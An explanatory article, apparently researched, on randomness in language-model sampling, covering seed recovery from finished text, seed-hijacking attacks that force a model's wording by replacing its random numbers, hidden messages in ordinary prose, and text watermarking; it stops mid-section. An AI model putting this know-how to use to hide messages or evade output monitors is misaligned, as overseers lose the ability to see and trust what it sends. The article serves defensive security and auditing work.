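# The randomness behind language model sampling: watermarks, hidden messages and seed attacks

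## How a language model draws its next word, and who can influence the draw

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Google's *Content generation parameters* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate, much simpler software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the response or the response reaches a length limit.

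The random pick is called sampling, or the draw. Its random numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. Several techniques and attacks rely on controlling or knowing these numbers: watermarks that identify machine-written text, messages hidden in ordinary prose, recovery of the seed from a finished text, and tampering that forces a model's wording.

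Most accounts of language models leave out the random number generator. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) separates computing the distribution from sampling, and distinguishes two descriptions of the sampling. The idealised description treats the next token as a truly random variable and ignores the generator. The literal description includes the generator, and under it the output only appears probabilistic. The idealised description is enough for someone who wants a good answer to a question, but not for someone who runs or audits a text-generation service, because other people can predict, copy or replace the generator.

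### From scores to probabilities

Suppose the text so far is "The sky this morning is" and there are only three possible next tokens: "grey" with probability 0.5, "overcast" with 0.3 and "dull" with 0.2. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

The model's raw output is a score for each token, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the software divides each one by a number T, the temperature, takes the exponential, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes temperature as controlling how sharp the distribution is, with a low temperature concentrating the probability on the leading token and a high one flattening the distribution. If the three probabilities above hold at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 they become 0.658,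 0.237 and 0.105, and at 2 they become 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "grey" approaches 1.

Many services then discard unlikely tokens. Top-k filtering keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p filtering, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a threshold p, so it keeps fewer tokens when most of the probability is on a few of them. After either filter, the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, setting k = 2 or p = 0.7 removes "dull" and raises "grey" to 0.625 and "overcast" to 0.375.

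Some services let users change the scores directly. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its programming interface, describes a "logit bias". The user names a token and a number between −100 and 100, and the software adds the number to that token's logit before sampling. At a temperature of 1, a bias of 1 on "overcast" would raise its probability from 0.3 to about 0.54. A bias of −100 should ban the token, and a bias of 100 should force it.

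### How much the draw decides

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, in bits. It is the sum of each token's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. In the example, "grey" contributes 0.50, "overcast" 0.52 and "dull" 0.46, for a total of about 1.49 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and three equally likely tokens would have 1.58. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy in the example to 1.23 bits.

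Entropy is zero when only one token is possible, and some steps come very close. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The 44th U.S. president was Barack", after which "Obama" is almost certain. If "Obama" alone reaches the top-p threshold, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own hardware, returns it without drawing a random number. Knowing the random numbers gives no advantage at such a step. A short factual answer may consist largely of these steps, while a story has many steps where several tokens are plausible, so length alone is a poor guide to how much of a watermark or hidden message could fit into a text.

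### Two rules for picking the token

Two sampling rules are in common use. They give every token exactly the same chance, but they consume random numbers differently.

The inverse transform lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. "Grey" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5, "overcast" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "dull" from 0.8 to 1. The generator supplies one number, and the token whose stretch contains it is the next token, so 0.62 selects "overcast". Because the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, it falls in a stretch of length 0.3 30% of the time.

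The exponential rule, which is equivalent to what statisticians call the Gumbel-max trick, gives every token its own random number u between 0 and 1. The software raises each u to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest result. If the generator supplies 0.40 for "grey", 0.70 for "overcast" and 0.30 for "dull", the software picks "overcast" again.

| Token | p | u | u^(1/p) | p/q, with q = −ln u | ln p + Gumbel noise |
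|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.546 | −0.606 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 0.841 | −0.173 |
| dull | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.166 | −1.795 |

The last two columns show the same rule as it appears in the research literature. Mächtle and colleagues take the largest p/q, where q is a random number from the exponential distribution and can be generated as −ln u. Rinberg and colleagues add Gumbel noise, which equals −ln q, to the logarithm of each probability and take the largest sum. Their column is therefore the logarithm of the one beside it. The winner is always the same in all three columns.

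This contest picks each token with exactly its probability p. Raising a token's number to the power 1/p puts unlikely tokens at a disadvantage, because a small p gives a high power, which drives the number towards zero. The chance that a token's result falls below some value x is x^p, so its result has probability density p·x^(p−1) at x. The token wins with that result if all its rivals fall below x. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the chance of that is x^(1−p). The density times this chance is p for every x, and integrating from x = 0 to 1 gives p as the token's overall chance of winning.

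The rule a service follows depends on its software. According to Mächtle and colleagues, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's Transformers library use the inverse transform with a generator called the Mersenne Twister, while vLLM, which serves models to many users at once, uses the exponential rule with a generator called Philox. At each step, the inverse transform needs one random number, while the exponential rule needs one for every candidate token.

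The rules also respond differently when the random numbers stay the same and the probabilities change. In the example, a top-k filter of 2 removes "dull". Under the inverse transform, "grey" now covers the line up to 0.625, so the number 0.62, which used to select "overcast", selects "grey". Under the exponential rule, "overcast" is still selected, because removing a lower-ranked word does not change which word ranks first. Beckers discusses researchers who rely on this stability when they ask what a model would have written if the prompt had been slightly different. With the Gumbel form and unchanged noise, the alternative text tends to stay close to the original. An auditor therefore needs a record of the sampling rule and the filter settings as well as the seed.

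### Fixing the seed fixes the text

Given the same seed, the generator produces the same sequence of numbers every time. If a model runs twice on the same prompt with the same seed and settings, the first probabilities and the first random number are the same in both runs, so the first token is too. Both runs then start the second step with identical text and choose the same second token, and this continues to the end of the response. The prompt, model, settings and seed therefore determine the whole text.

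A 32-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. If each of 300 tokens had the example's 1.49 bits, ideal randomness would spread the choice over roughly 2^446 texts. The seed has 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so it can lead to at most that many texts for a given prompt. A computer can try every value, which is how Mächtle and colleagues recovered seeds from finished text.

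Real systems don't repeat their outputs quite this reliably, because rounding in the arithmetic varies with factors such as how many requests a server is handling at once. Companies therefore avoid promising identical responses. Google chooses a random seed by default and, when a user fixes one, makes only a "best effort" to return the same response. Microsoft warns that longer responses generally vary more, even with the seed set. In an earlier guide, OpenAI told developers to expect outputs that would "mostly be identical". Its current reference page marks the seed setting as deprecated.

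### Who can touch the draw, and who can only watch

Users of the leading hosted models have lost much of their control over sampling. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for a model that Anthropic launched in June 2026, requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset, top-p to be at least 0.99, and top-k to be unset. For the later Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three settings. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, one Google model accepts custom values but ignores them. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists the same settings as deprecated and asks developers to remove them. LiteLLM, which makes software that passes requests to many companies' models, tells its users that OpenAI rejects requests that set a temperature for GPT-6 Astra.

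None of this applies to someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, on their own machine. That person is the user, provider and server operator, so they choose the settings, the generator and the seed, and can log every number. Seeds that users can set and that reliably determine the text are therefore found mainly in self-run models and services built on them.

Every hosted model runs on an inference server, the machine and software that run the model and perform the draw. An intruder, a dishonest employee or a tampered software package could change what the server does. Rinberg and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which an adversary on the server can alter every outgoing message. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows on several small models that an attacker can choose the words by replacing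 only the random numbers, without changing the model's probabilities. Safety training doesn't protect against this, because it changes the probabilities and not the draw.

An outsider who reads the finished text has the least information. The text does not show where one token ended and the next began. "Hello", for example, may have been a single token, or "Hell" followed by "o". But if the model is public, the outsider can still run it on the text and estimate how probable each token was. Users of some hosted services can get some of these probabilities without a copy of the model. OpenAI describes an option that returns the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position.

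| Who | Can change | Can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Model, filters, generator and seed | Probabilities, seed, random numbers and text |
| Someone who controls the inference server | Random numbers and outgoing text, with or without the provider's consent | The same, for every request the server handles |
| A user who can set the seed | Prompt, seed and whatever settings the service accepts | The text, sometimes the leading probabilities; with a copy of the model and its sampler, nearly the whole draw |
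| An outsider who sees only text | Nothing | The words; with a copy of the model, estimated probabilities and in some cases the seed |
| The model | The probabilities | The tokens already drawn, which return to it as input |

The model strongly influences the wording, because it can make one token so probable that almost any random number selects it, or give a dozen tokens a realistic chance. But in an ordinary system, the model doesn't receive the seed or the random numbers as input and can't set them. If it gives "overcast" a probability of 0.3, its computation doesn't determine whether this is one of the three times in ten that "overcast" appears.

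This division of labour creates a security risk for the provider, because an outsider might predict the random numbers or an intruder might replace them. It could also let the provider choose the numbers so that the text carries a mark that readers cannot see but a secret key reveals. Someone on the server, or a user who can set the seed, might even use the numbers to send a hidden message in text that looks ordinary to everyone else.

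## Choosing a random number generator that cannot be predicted or replaced

An outsider can predict a service's random numbers by exploiting a short seed or a weak generator, and a provider can prevent this by using a longer seed and a stronger generator. Replacing the numbers requires access to the inference server or its software, and a better generator doesn't stop an intruder who has that access. The common tools for running language models were designed for speed and repeatability, and their default settings give little protection against either attack.

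### Default generators and seeds

llama.cpp uses the Mersenne Twister, a fast generator from 1998, with a 32-bit seed. Debian's *llama-server*, a manual page for the program's server version, gives the default seed setting as −1, which tells the program to pick a seed at random. The code change llama.cpp's *llama : move random seed generation to the samplers* shows where that seed comes from. The program asks the machine's own source of randomness, and falls back on the system clock if that source is only pseudorandom.

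PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath many other tools, generates random numbers with the Mersenne Twister on an ordinary processor (CPU) and with Philox on a graphics processor (GPU), according to a survey of popular frameworks in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026). The *Generator* page of PyTorch's current documentation confirms that the GPU uses Philox and that seeds can be up to 64 bits long. If nobody sets a seed, PyTorch takes one from the operating system, except on 32-bit Windows, where Prabhu and colleagues found that it uses the system time. Hugging Face's Transformers library normally runs on PyTorch and takes its random numbers from there, so its generator also depends on the hardware.

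vLLM is different because its default seed is a published constant. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current engine sets the seed to 0 unless the operator chooses another value, and the operator can't leave it unset. The reason is practical. A large model runs as several cooperating processes, and in some techniques they must all draw the same token. One example is speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. An outsider would still need to know how many random numbers the server had used before a given request, which depends on its traffic. But the seed itself is no secret, and every restart begins the same sequence again.

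Two 2026 papers disagree about which generator vLLM uses. Mächtle and colleagues name Philox, while You and colleagues name the Mersenne Twister. PyTorch's documentation points to Philox for the usual GPU installation. The Mersenne Twister fits an older CPU setup, in which vLLM's *topk topp sampler* drew its noise through PyTorch. vLLM's current reference page for that code lists SplitMix64 for CPUs. The GPU code is also changing, since the sampler announced for vLLM's *Model Runner V2* produces random numbers inside its own GPU program. An auditor should therefore check the installed version rather than rely on either paper.

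| Software | Generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Mersenne Twister | Random 32-bit number, with the system clock as a fallback |
| PyTorch on a CPU | Mersenne Twister | Random number from the operating system; system time on 32-bit Windows |
| PyTorch on a GPU | Philox | Random number from the operating system |
| Hugging Face Transformers | PyTorch's generator for that hardware | As for PyTorch |
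| vLLM on a GPU | Philox when it samples through PyTorch; the newer sampler has its own generator | 0 |
| vLLM on a CPU | SplitMix64 in the current version | 0 |

### How an outsider can work out the seed

An outsider who has a finished text, the prompt and a copy of the model can calculate how probable each token was. In the earlier example, "overcast" covered the stretch of the line from 0.5 to 0.8. If the text contains "overcast" at that point, the generator must have supplied a number in that stretch. Only about 30% of all seeds produce such a number at that step, so the outsider can rule out the other 70%. If the next token had a probability of 0.5, the outsider can rule out about half of the remaining seeds.

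The expected number of wrong seeds that would produce the same text is the number of possible seeds times the product of the token probabilities. A token of probability p removes log₂(1/p) bits of uncertainty about the seed, and the average of this is the entropy per token. Identifying a 32-bit seed therefore takes about 32 bits of entropy, which is about 22 tokens at the example's 1.49 bits per token, or 320 tokens at 0.1 bits per token.

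Mächtle and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models, with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, running in llama.cpp. Each model answered 125 prompts from five kinds of writing, with a new random 32-bit seed each time and a limit of 500 tokens. When the researchers knew the prompt, they recovered the exact seed for 84.5% of the 750 texts. A successful search took 34 seconds on average on a single high-end GPU.

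The success rate depended heavily on the kind of text. In a separate sample, the researchers counted how often a single token had all the probability, in which case the random number did not affect which token was chosen.

| Kind of text | Seeds recovered, prompt known | Tokens with no real alternative |
|---|---|---|
| News in English | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| News in German | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Stories | 92.7% | 3.9% |
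| Answers to biomedical questions | 80.0% | 8.1% |
| Program code | 56.7% | 24.4% |

Code has many brackets, keywords and indents that the preceding text almost completely determines, and these tokens reveal nothing about the seed. This is why the search finished without finding a unique seed in 72 of the 116 failed cases. The other 44 searches reached the researchers' 100-second limit because the text could have come from too many different token sequences. A longer search might recover some of those seeds.

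### Hiding the prompt, lowering the temperature and editing the text

Keeping the prompt secret protects the seed less than it seems to. Without the prompt, an outsider can only estimate the token probabilities, so even the correct seed will fail to match some of the tokens. But wrong seeds match only by chance, so over a long enough text the correct seed has far more matches than any other. Mächtle and colleagues found that guessing the prompt gave no better estimates than leaving it blank.

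Seed recovery without the prompt was close to zero at 100 tokens, but most combinations of model and text type reached 100% by 600 to 800 tokens. At the longest length available, 24 of the 30 combinations were at 100%. Code was again the exception, with no seeds recovered for two models and half recovered for a third. Searching all 4.3 billion seeds took about 12 seconds, not counting the time to run the model on the text.

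These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers used a temperature of 1.1, which had worked best in an earlier test, and tested only about ten texts for each combination. They also switched off top-p filtering. With the filter on, an outsider without the prompt can't tell at which tokens llama.cpp skipped the draw. llama.cpp's default top-p is 0.95, so the results without the prompt don't cover its default settings. The results with the prompt include top-p filtering, and a provider can't assume every prompt will stay secret.

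Temperature had the largest effect. In a smaller test without the prompt, recovery always failed at a temperature of 0.1, but succeeded in 17% to 19% of cases at 0.5, 42% to 46% at 0.7, and 66% to 74% at 1.1. In the example, the probability of "grey" rises from 0.5 to 0.994 at a temperature of 0.1, so nearly every seed produces that word and fits the text. Lowering the temperature this far is a poor way to protect a service, because an outsider who has the model and the prompt can then predict most of the text without knowing the seed.

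All of these results are for unedited model output. Deleting a sentence puts the later tokens out of line with the generator's sequence, and paraphrasing replaces many of the words that the draw selected. Both should make recovery harder, but Mächtle and colleagues didn't measure by how much. Many people copy a response without changing it, so a provider shouldn't rely on editing for protection.

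The outsider also needs the token probabilities. Some closed services reveal a few of them, but a copy of the model provides them all, so the published results apply mainly to open-weight models.

### How long a seed needs to be

The fewer possible seeds there are, the less computation it takes to try them all. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, demonstrates this with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose reference software chose seeds from only about 100,000 values (17 bits). The researchers generated 1,000 images and recovered the correct seed for every one.

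A seed can also have less uncertainty than its length suggests. If the software takes it from the system clock, an outsider who knows roughly when the server started has few values to try. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that a ten-second window, measured in microseconds, leaves only 23 bits. They also found that one version of Keras, a popular machine-learning library, draws its seed from a billion values, or 30 bits, and that another version uses the same fixed string every time.

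Each extra bit in a seed doubles the work of trying every possible value. If a GPU can test all 32-bit seeds in 12 seconds, it would need more than 1,600 years to test all 64-bit seeds. That is impractical for most people, but 10,000 such GPUs could finish in about two months. Mächtle and colleagues leave 64-bit seeds to future work and suggest that faster search methods might make them practical to search. Trying every 128-bit seed would take another 18 billion billion times as long, which is impractical for any foreseeable computer.

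A longer seed therefore makes exhaustive search impractical, but it doesn't help if a weakness in the generator lets an attacker avoid the search.

### Why statistical quality is not enough

You et al. note that 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister are enough to reconstruct its complete internal state. Anyone who has the state can calculate every later number, however long the original seed was. A finished text doesn't directly expose these outputs, because each token reveals only the range in which a number fell. The weakness therefore matters most when someone can see the raw numbers.

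The Mersenne Twister updates an internal state from one number to the next, which makes it awkward to use on a GPU that runs thousands of calculations at once. In *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011), Salmon, Moraes and colleagues proposed generators that count upwards and scramble each count with a key. Each part of the GPU can start at its own place in the count, without waiting for the others. Philox and a related generator, Threefry, work this way. JAX, a machine-learning library from Google, uses Threefry by default.

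Philox's scrambling step resembles a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size pieces. But *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) points out that Philox's designers deliberately weakened the cipher to make it faster. This did little harm to Philox's statistical quality. *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026) ran Philox from 2,002 different starting states through a demanding set of 106 tests, and Philox failed each test at most 43 times, or in 2.1% of runs. The same study notes that Philox's makers say it is unsuitable for cryptography.

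A random number generator can pass statistical tests and still be predictable. The tests check for particular patterns, such as too many ones or numbers that repeat too often, but an attacker can look for any pattern, including those visible only to someone who knows how the generator works.

In *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* (2025, last revised May 2026), Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues looked for such patterns in Philox and Threefry and showed "practical and low-cost attacks" on the generators. They propose a cryptographically secure and well-understood replacement, which they find has a negligible effect on the overall running time of AI workloads. The paper's keywords include Speck, a fast block cipher. The researchers also advise using strong generators even where security seems unimportant, because security requirements have often appeared later.

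These attacks target the generators themselves, so an operator can't use them to estimate how often someone could recover a Philox seed from a language model's text. Mächtle and colleagues adapted their seed-recovery method to the exponential rule that vLLM uses and found in experiments that it worked, but they published success rates only for llama.cpp. A vLLM operator should take the risk seriously but not assume that the 84.5% figure applies.

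### What a cryptographic generator adds, and what it costs

A cryptographic generator must meet a stricter standard, under which no practical algorithm can tell its output from truly random numbers, even if the attacker knows everything about how the generator works except the seed. This also rules out prediction, because an attacker who could predict the next number could tell the output from random numbers. The operating system seeds a strong cipher or hash function with unpredictable physical events, such as the timing of keystrokes and electrical noise. Linux and Windows both provide such a generator to every program.

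Researchers report different slowdowns from cryptographic generators, largely because they measured different tasks. Some measured private training, which adds random noise to a model's updates so that outsiders can't extract individual records from the model. *High-Speed Secure Random Number Generator Co-Processors for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, a position paper, found that a cryptographic generator made a single step of private training take 43% to 530% longer. Prabhu and colleagues measured a 16.5% increase in time for the private training of a small image model.

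Protecting text generation should take much less computation than protecting private training, which typically needs a random number for every parameter in every update, and that can mean billions at a time. Text generation needs at most one per candidate token at each step. Producing these numbers takes little computation compared with running a large model, which is consistent with the negligible overhead that Alich and colleagues report.

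Availability may be a bigger obstacle than speed. According to Prabhu and colleagues, the only cryptographic generator for PyTorch is an add-on called torchcsprng. Its developers haven't updated it since 2021, and it takes extra effort to make it work with current versions of PyTorch. A provider who wants a cryptographic generator may therefore have to change the sampling code.

### Tampering with the generator

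Tampering with generators has a long history. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed the standards institute NIST to include a generator called Dual EC DRBG in a standard. The first draft appeared in 2004, and by 2005 cryptographers were raising concerns. Some suspected that the NSA had built in a secret way to predict the output. The security company RSA nevertheless made it the default in its encryption library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed that the NSA had a covert programme to weaken encryption standards.

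Dahiya and colleagues showed that tampering with the generator can also mislead people about the safety of an AI system. They studied randomised smoothing, which measures how well a model withstands small changes to its input. The method adds random noise to the input many times and counts how often the model gives the same answer. By changing one bit in every 64 that the generator produced, they made the method misstate the model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed NIST's randomness tests with their default settings.

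An operator can't establish that a generator is sound by testing its output. An attacker who knows the seed of a strong generator can predict its numbers without distorting them, and the numbers would pass every statistical test because they look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

Prabhu and colleagues group attacks by whether the attacker controls the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. Controlling the framework gives the attacker the most power but is also easier to notice. The researchers know of no framework they surveyed that runs its generators through a full set of statistical tests. Most check only simple things, such as whether the same seed gives the same output twice.

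They also built a defence called RNGGuard, which searches a library's code for functions that use random numbers and replaces insecure ones with safer versions when the program runs. An optional mode tests the numbers continuously. In ordinary training of the image model, one pass through the data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in the basic mode and 132 seconds in the testing mode. RNGGuard caught one deliberate attack, in which a function returned numbers from the wrong distribution. The researchers evaluated it on training, not on text generation. It runs inside the program it protects, so an intruder who can change that program could disable it.

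You et al. attacked language models by tampering with their random numbers. The attacker has already compromised the software that supplies them and can see the token probabilities. Each time the model is about to draw a token, the attacker substitutes a number that selects the desired one. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 538 of 540 attempts produced exactly the planned text. The two failures involved tokens with a probability below one in ten million, which was too small for the precision of the software's numbers. All attempts succeeded on four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

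The high success rate is unsurprising, because someone who chooses the random numbers chooses the token. An intruder with this much access could also overwrite the text. You et al. argue that changing the numbers is harder to detect, since the model, the prompt and the probabilities all stay the same. This is true if a monitor examines only those things. Their claim that the attack also evades perplexity monitoring is doubtful. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, and a text becomes extremely unlikely if the attacker forces several words that each had a one-in-a-million chance. A monitor that compares the selected tokens with their probabilities should detect this. An attacker who only switched between likely words would be much harder to detect.

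### Whether quantum random numbers solve the problem

You et al. propose taking the random numbers from a quantum device, a card inside the server that measures tiny fluctuations in light. No one can predict these measurements, even with unlimited computing power. In tests, the attack succeeded in all 100 attempts against the software generator and in none of 100 against the quantum device. The device increased the typical time per token by only 0.6%, but the slowest 5% of tokens took much longer.

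The test doesn't show that the quantum device would stop an intruder. You and colleagues reject cryptographic generators as a defence because an attacker who can replace the generator can return any number, however strong the original algorithm was. The same argument applies to the quantum device, because its numbers pass through software before they select a token. An attacker who can replace one function could also replace the function that reads the device. In the experiment, the attacker controlled the software generator and left the quantum source alone, so the result shows only that the attack fails when the attacker doesn't control the numbers.

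The experiment's design makes this problem more serious. For speed, the server read from a stored file of 50 million numbers, which it accessed through ordinary memory, instead of reading the card at each draw. An attacker could copy the file to learn the numbers in advance, or alter it to choose them. The paper's threat model already gives the attacker direct access to the memory of the program that runs the model.

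You et al. acknowledge that an attacker could tamper with the hardware or its driver, the software that connects it to the operating system. They consider this much harder than changing a software library. That may be right, but an attacker who can change the sampling software doesn't need to touch the driver. The attacker could intercept the numbers after they leave the card or change the token after it is selected.

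The paper also recommends testing the device's output continuously with the NIST suite. Dahiya and colleagues' altered generator passed that suite, so a clean result wouldn't rule out tampering. They also list drawbacks of hardware generators. A device can fail in ways that software can't easily detect, its output may depend on the environment, and it's hard to judge how much randomness it provides. It also can't repeat a sequence, so the provider would have to store every number to check a past response.

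Random numbers from a quantum device cannot be predicted if they stay secret until they are used. A cryptographic generator with a good seed is also unpredictable for all practical purposes, and it costs less and can reproduce its output from the same seed. A hardware device is more useful as one of several sources for that seed, because a cryptographic generator that mixes them stays unpredictable as long as at least one source is unpredictable.

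### Which measure answers which threat

To keep outsiders from predicting its random numbers, the provider needs both a cryptographic generator and a long seed. An attacker can try every possible 32-bit seed even if the generator is cryptographic, and a long seed doesn't fix the weaknesses of the Mersenne Twister or Philox. A sensible minimum is a new 128-bit seed for each request, taken from the operating system's cryptographic generator. llama.cpp accepts only 32-bit seeds and PyTorch only 64-bit ones, so this requires changing the sampler itself, not just a setting. Until then, vLLM operators can at least replace the default seed of 0 with a random one at every start, and give the same seed to all of the model's processes.

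A user who sets the seed may be able to reproduce the draw or use the seed to carry a message, so the simplest protection is to let only the provider set seeds. If users need repeatable responses, the provider can combine the number each user supplies with a secret key and use the result as the seed. The same request then gives the same random numbers, but the user can't calculate them. Employees who can read stored seeds have the same power as a user who sets them, so the provider should limit access to those records too.

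Only control over the software and the server protects against an intruder replacing the random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues mention Sigstore and in-toto, which let an operator check where software came from and whether anyone has changed it since. These checks don't help if the published version is itself insecure, and they can miss an attack on the publisher. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which You and colleagues cite as a precedent, intruders placed malicious code in an update before the company signed it, so the signature was valid. A provider should therefore also restrict who can change the sampling code, review changes to it, and compare the running program with an approved copy. That comparison should run from a separate machine, because an intruder who controls the server can falsify any check the server performs on itself.

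## Building a watermark into the draw

A provider that controls its sampler's random numbers can use them to mark its text. Instead of drawing fresh numbers at each step, the sampler computes them from the last few tokens and a secret watermark key. It uses a pseudorandom function, which always returns the same numbers for the same key and tokens, but whose output looks random to anyone without the key. Someone who has the key can later recompute the numbers at each position in a text and check whether the tokens agree with them more often than chance would explain.

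*Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes the watermark of the French AI company Mistral, illustrates this with coin tosses. Twelve tosses of a fair coin have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching a run of 12 tosses generated from a secret seed.

The tokens that enter the function form the watermark's window. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta with a three-token window. Using a window makes a watermark more robust to edits than using one secret seed for the whole response, because the random numbers depend only on nearby text. The detector can start anywhere in the text and realigns a few tokens after an edit. It usually needs neither the prompt nor the model. The function has to be as strong as a cryptographic generator, because an outsider who could work backwards from its output would obtain the key.

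Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, distinguish three kinds of watermark by what the key does. It can add a bias to the logits, transform the resulting probabilities, or leave the probabilities unchanged and determine which token the sampler picks.

### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known design of the first kind in 2023. At each step, the software uses the key and the window to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest. It adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token, converts the logits to probabilities and draws a token with ordinary random numbers. The detector recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

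If the green tokens had a total probability of G before the bias, at a temperature of 1 they have this afterwards:

G′ = G·e^δ / (1 + G·(e^δ − 1))

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) gives γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 as the usual values. If green tokens start with half the probability, these settings raise their share to 88%. In the example "The sky this morning is", suppose only "overcast" is green. Its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76, while "grey" falls from 0.5 to 0.17 and "dull" from 0.2 to 0.07. The bias has little effect when the model is nearly certain. A red token with a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.993.

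Another window may put "grey" on the green list, but these shifts don't quite cancel out. If all eight green and red combinations of the three words are equally likely, the average probability of "grey" is 0.46 instead of 0.5, and that of "dull" is 0.23 instead of 0.2. The bias flattens the distribution, so less likely words appear slightly too often over a long text. A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but flattens the distribution more.

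### What distortion-free means

A distortion-free watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's report on its watermark, gave an example in an interview with the science journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Without the watermark, a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys is still 50%.

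A provider normally uses one key, and under that key the probability at a given step is 70% or 30%. The guarantee is still useful because the window changes from step to step, and each new window produces a new set of numbers under the same key. The preferences therefore vary, and no kind of word is favoured overall. The green list's preferences also vary, but they favour weaker candidates on average.

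### Aaronson's exponential rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first distortion-free design in 2022. It uses the exponential rule already found in some inference software, but derives each candidate token's random number from the key and the window. If R(v) is the number for token v and p(v) is its probability after temperature and filtering, the sampler still picks the token with the largest R(v)^(1/p(v)).

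With the numbers from the earlier example (0.40 for "grey", 0.70 for "overcast" and 0.30 for "dull"), "overcast" wins again. The detector later recomputes the 0.70 for "overcast" and gives the token a score of −ln(1 − 0.70), or 1.20. These scores average 1 in text written without the key, and more in watermarked text because tokens with large numbers tend to win. The detector can compute them without the model's probabilities.

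The rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so it doesn't distort the distribution at any single step. But the key and the window completely determine the choice, so the same prompt always leads to the same response, as with a fixed seed. A user who resends a prompt to get another version of a poem gets the same poem again.

### Why repeated contexts weaken the guarantee

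The same problem can occur within one response. Suppose a poem uses the line "The sky this morning is" twice, with the same probabilities for the next word each time. With ordinary sampling, the two lines end in the same word 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). With the exponential rule, the repeated window produces the same numbers, so the endings always match. Averaged over keys, each ending still has the right probabilities on its own, but the combination of the two endings does not.

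Researchers therefore distinguish a weaker and a stronger guarantee. A sampler is single-token distortion-free if each token keeps its probability given the text before it, and single-sequence distortion-free if the entire response also keeps its probability. Reusing a window's numbers preserves only the first property. Sander and colleagues note that windows repeat often in code and long reasoning, so this is a practical concern. A repeated token can also make the next window a repeat, so the watermark may make the text more likely to keep repeating itself.

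One remedy is repeated context masking, from the SynthID-Text paper. The sampler stores the windows it has used in a response, and when one recurs, it draws the next token with fresh random numbers. This restores the guarantee for the whole response, but the tokens drawn this way carry no watermark.

AutoMark, a 2026 design by Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, keeps the mark by treating the exponential rule as a race. Each token has a lane of length −ln R(v) and runs at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish becomes the next token. In the example, the lanes are 0.92 for "grey", 0.36 for "overcast" and 1.20 for "dull". "Overcast" finishes after 1.19 units of time, when "grey" has 0.32 of its lane left and "dull" has 0.97. These leftovers have the same distribution as newly drawn lanes, because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the distance already run doesn't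 affect the odds of how much remains. When the window recurs, the sampler can continue from the leftovers with a new lane for the winner, and the draw is independent of the first one.

If the sampler starts afresh for each response, neither remedy makes two responses to the same prompt differ. That requires another source of randomness.

### A stored sequence of random numbers

In 2023, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford designed a watermark that doesn't use the window. Their key is a long list of random entries that the provider fixes in advance. For each response, the sampler starts at a random place in the list, uses one entry per token and returns to the top if it reaches the end.

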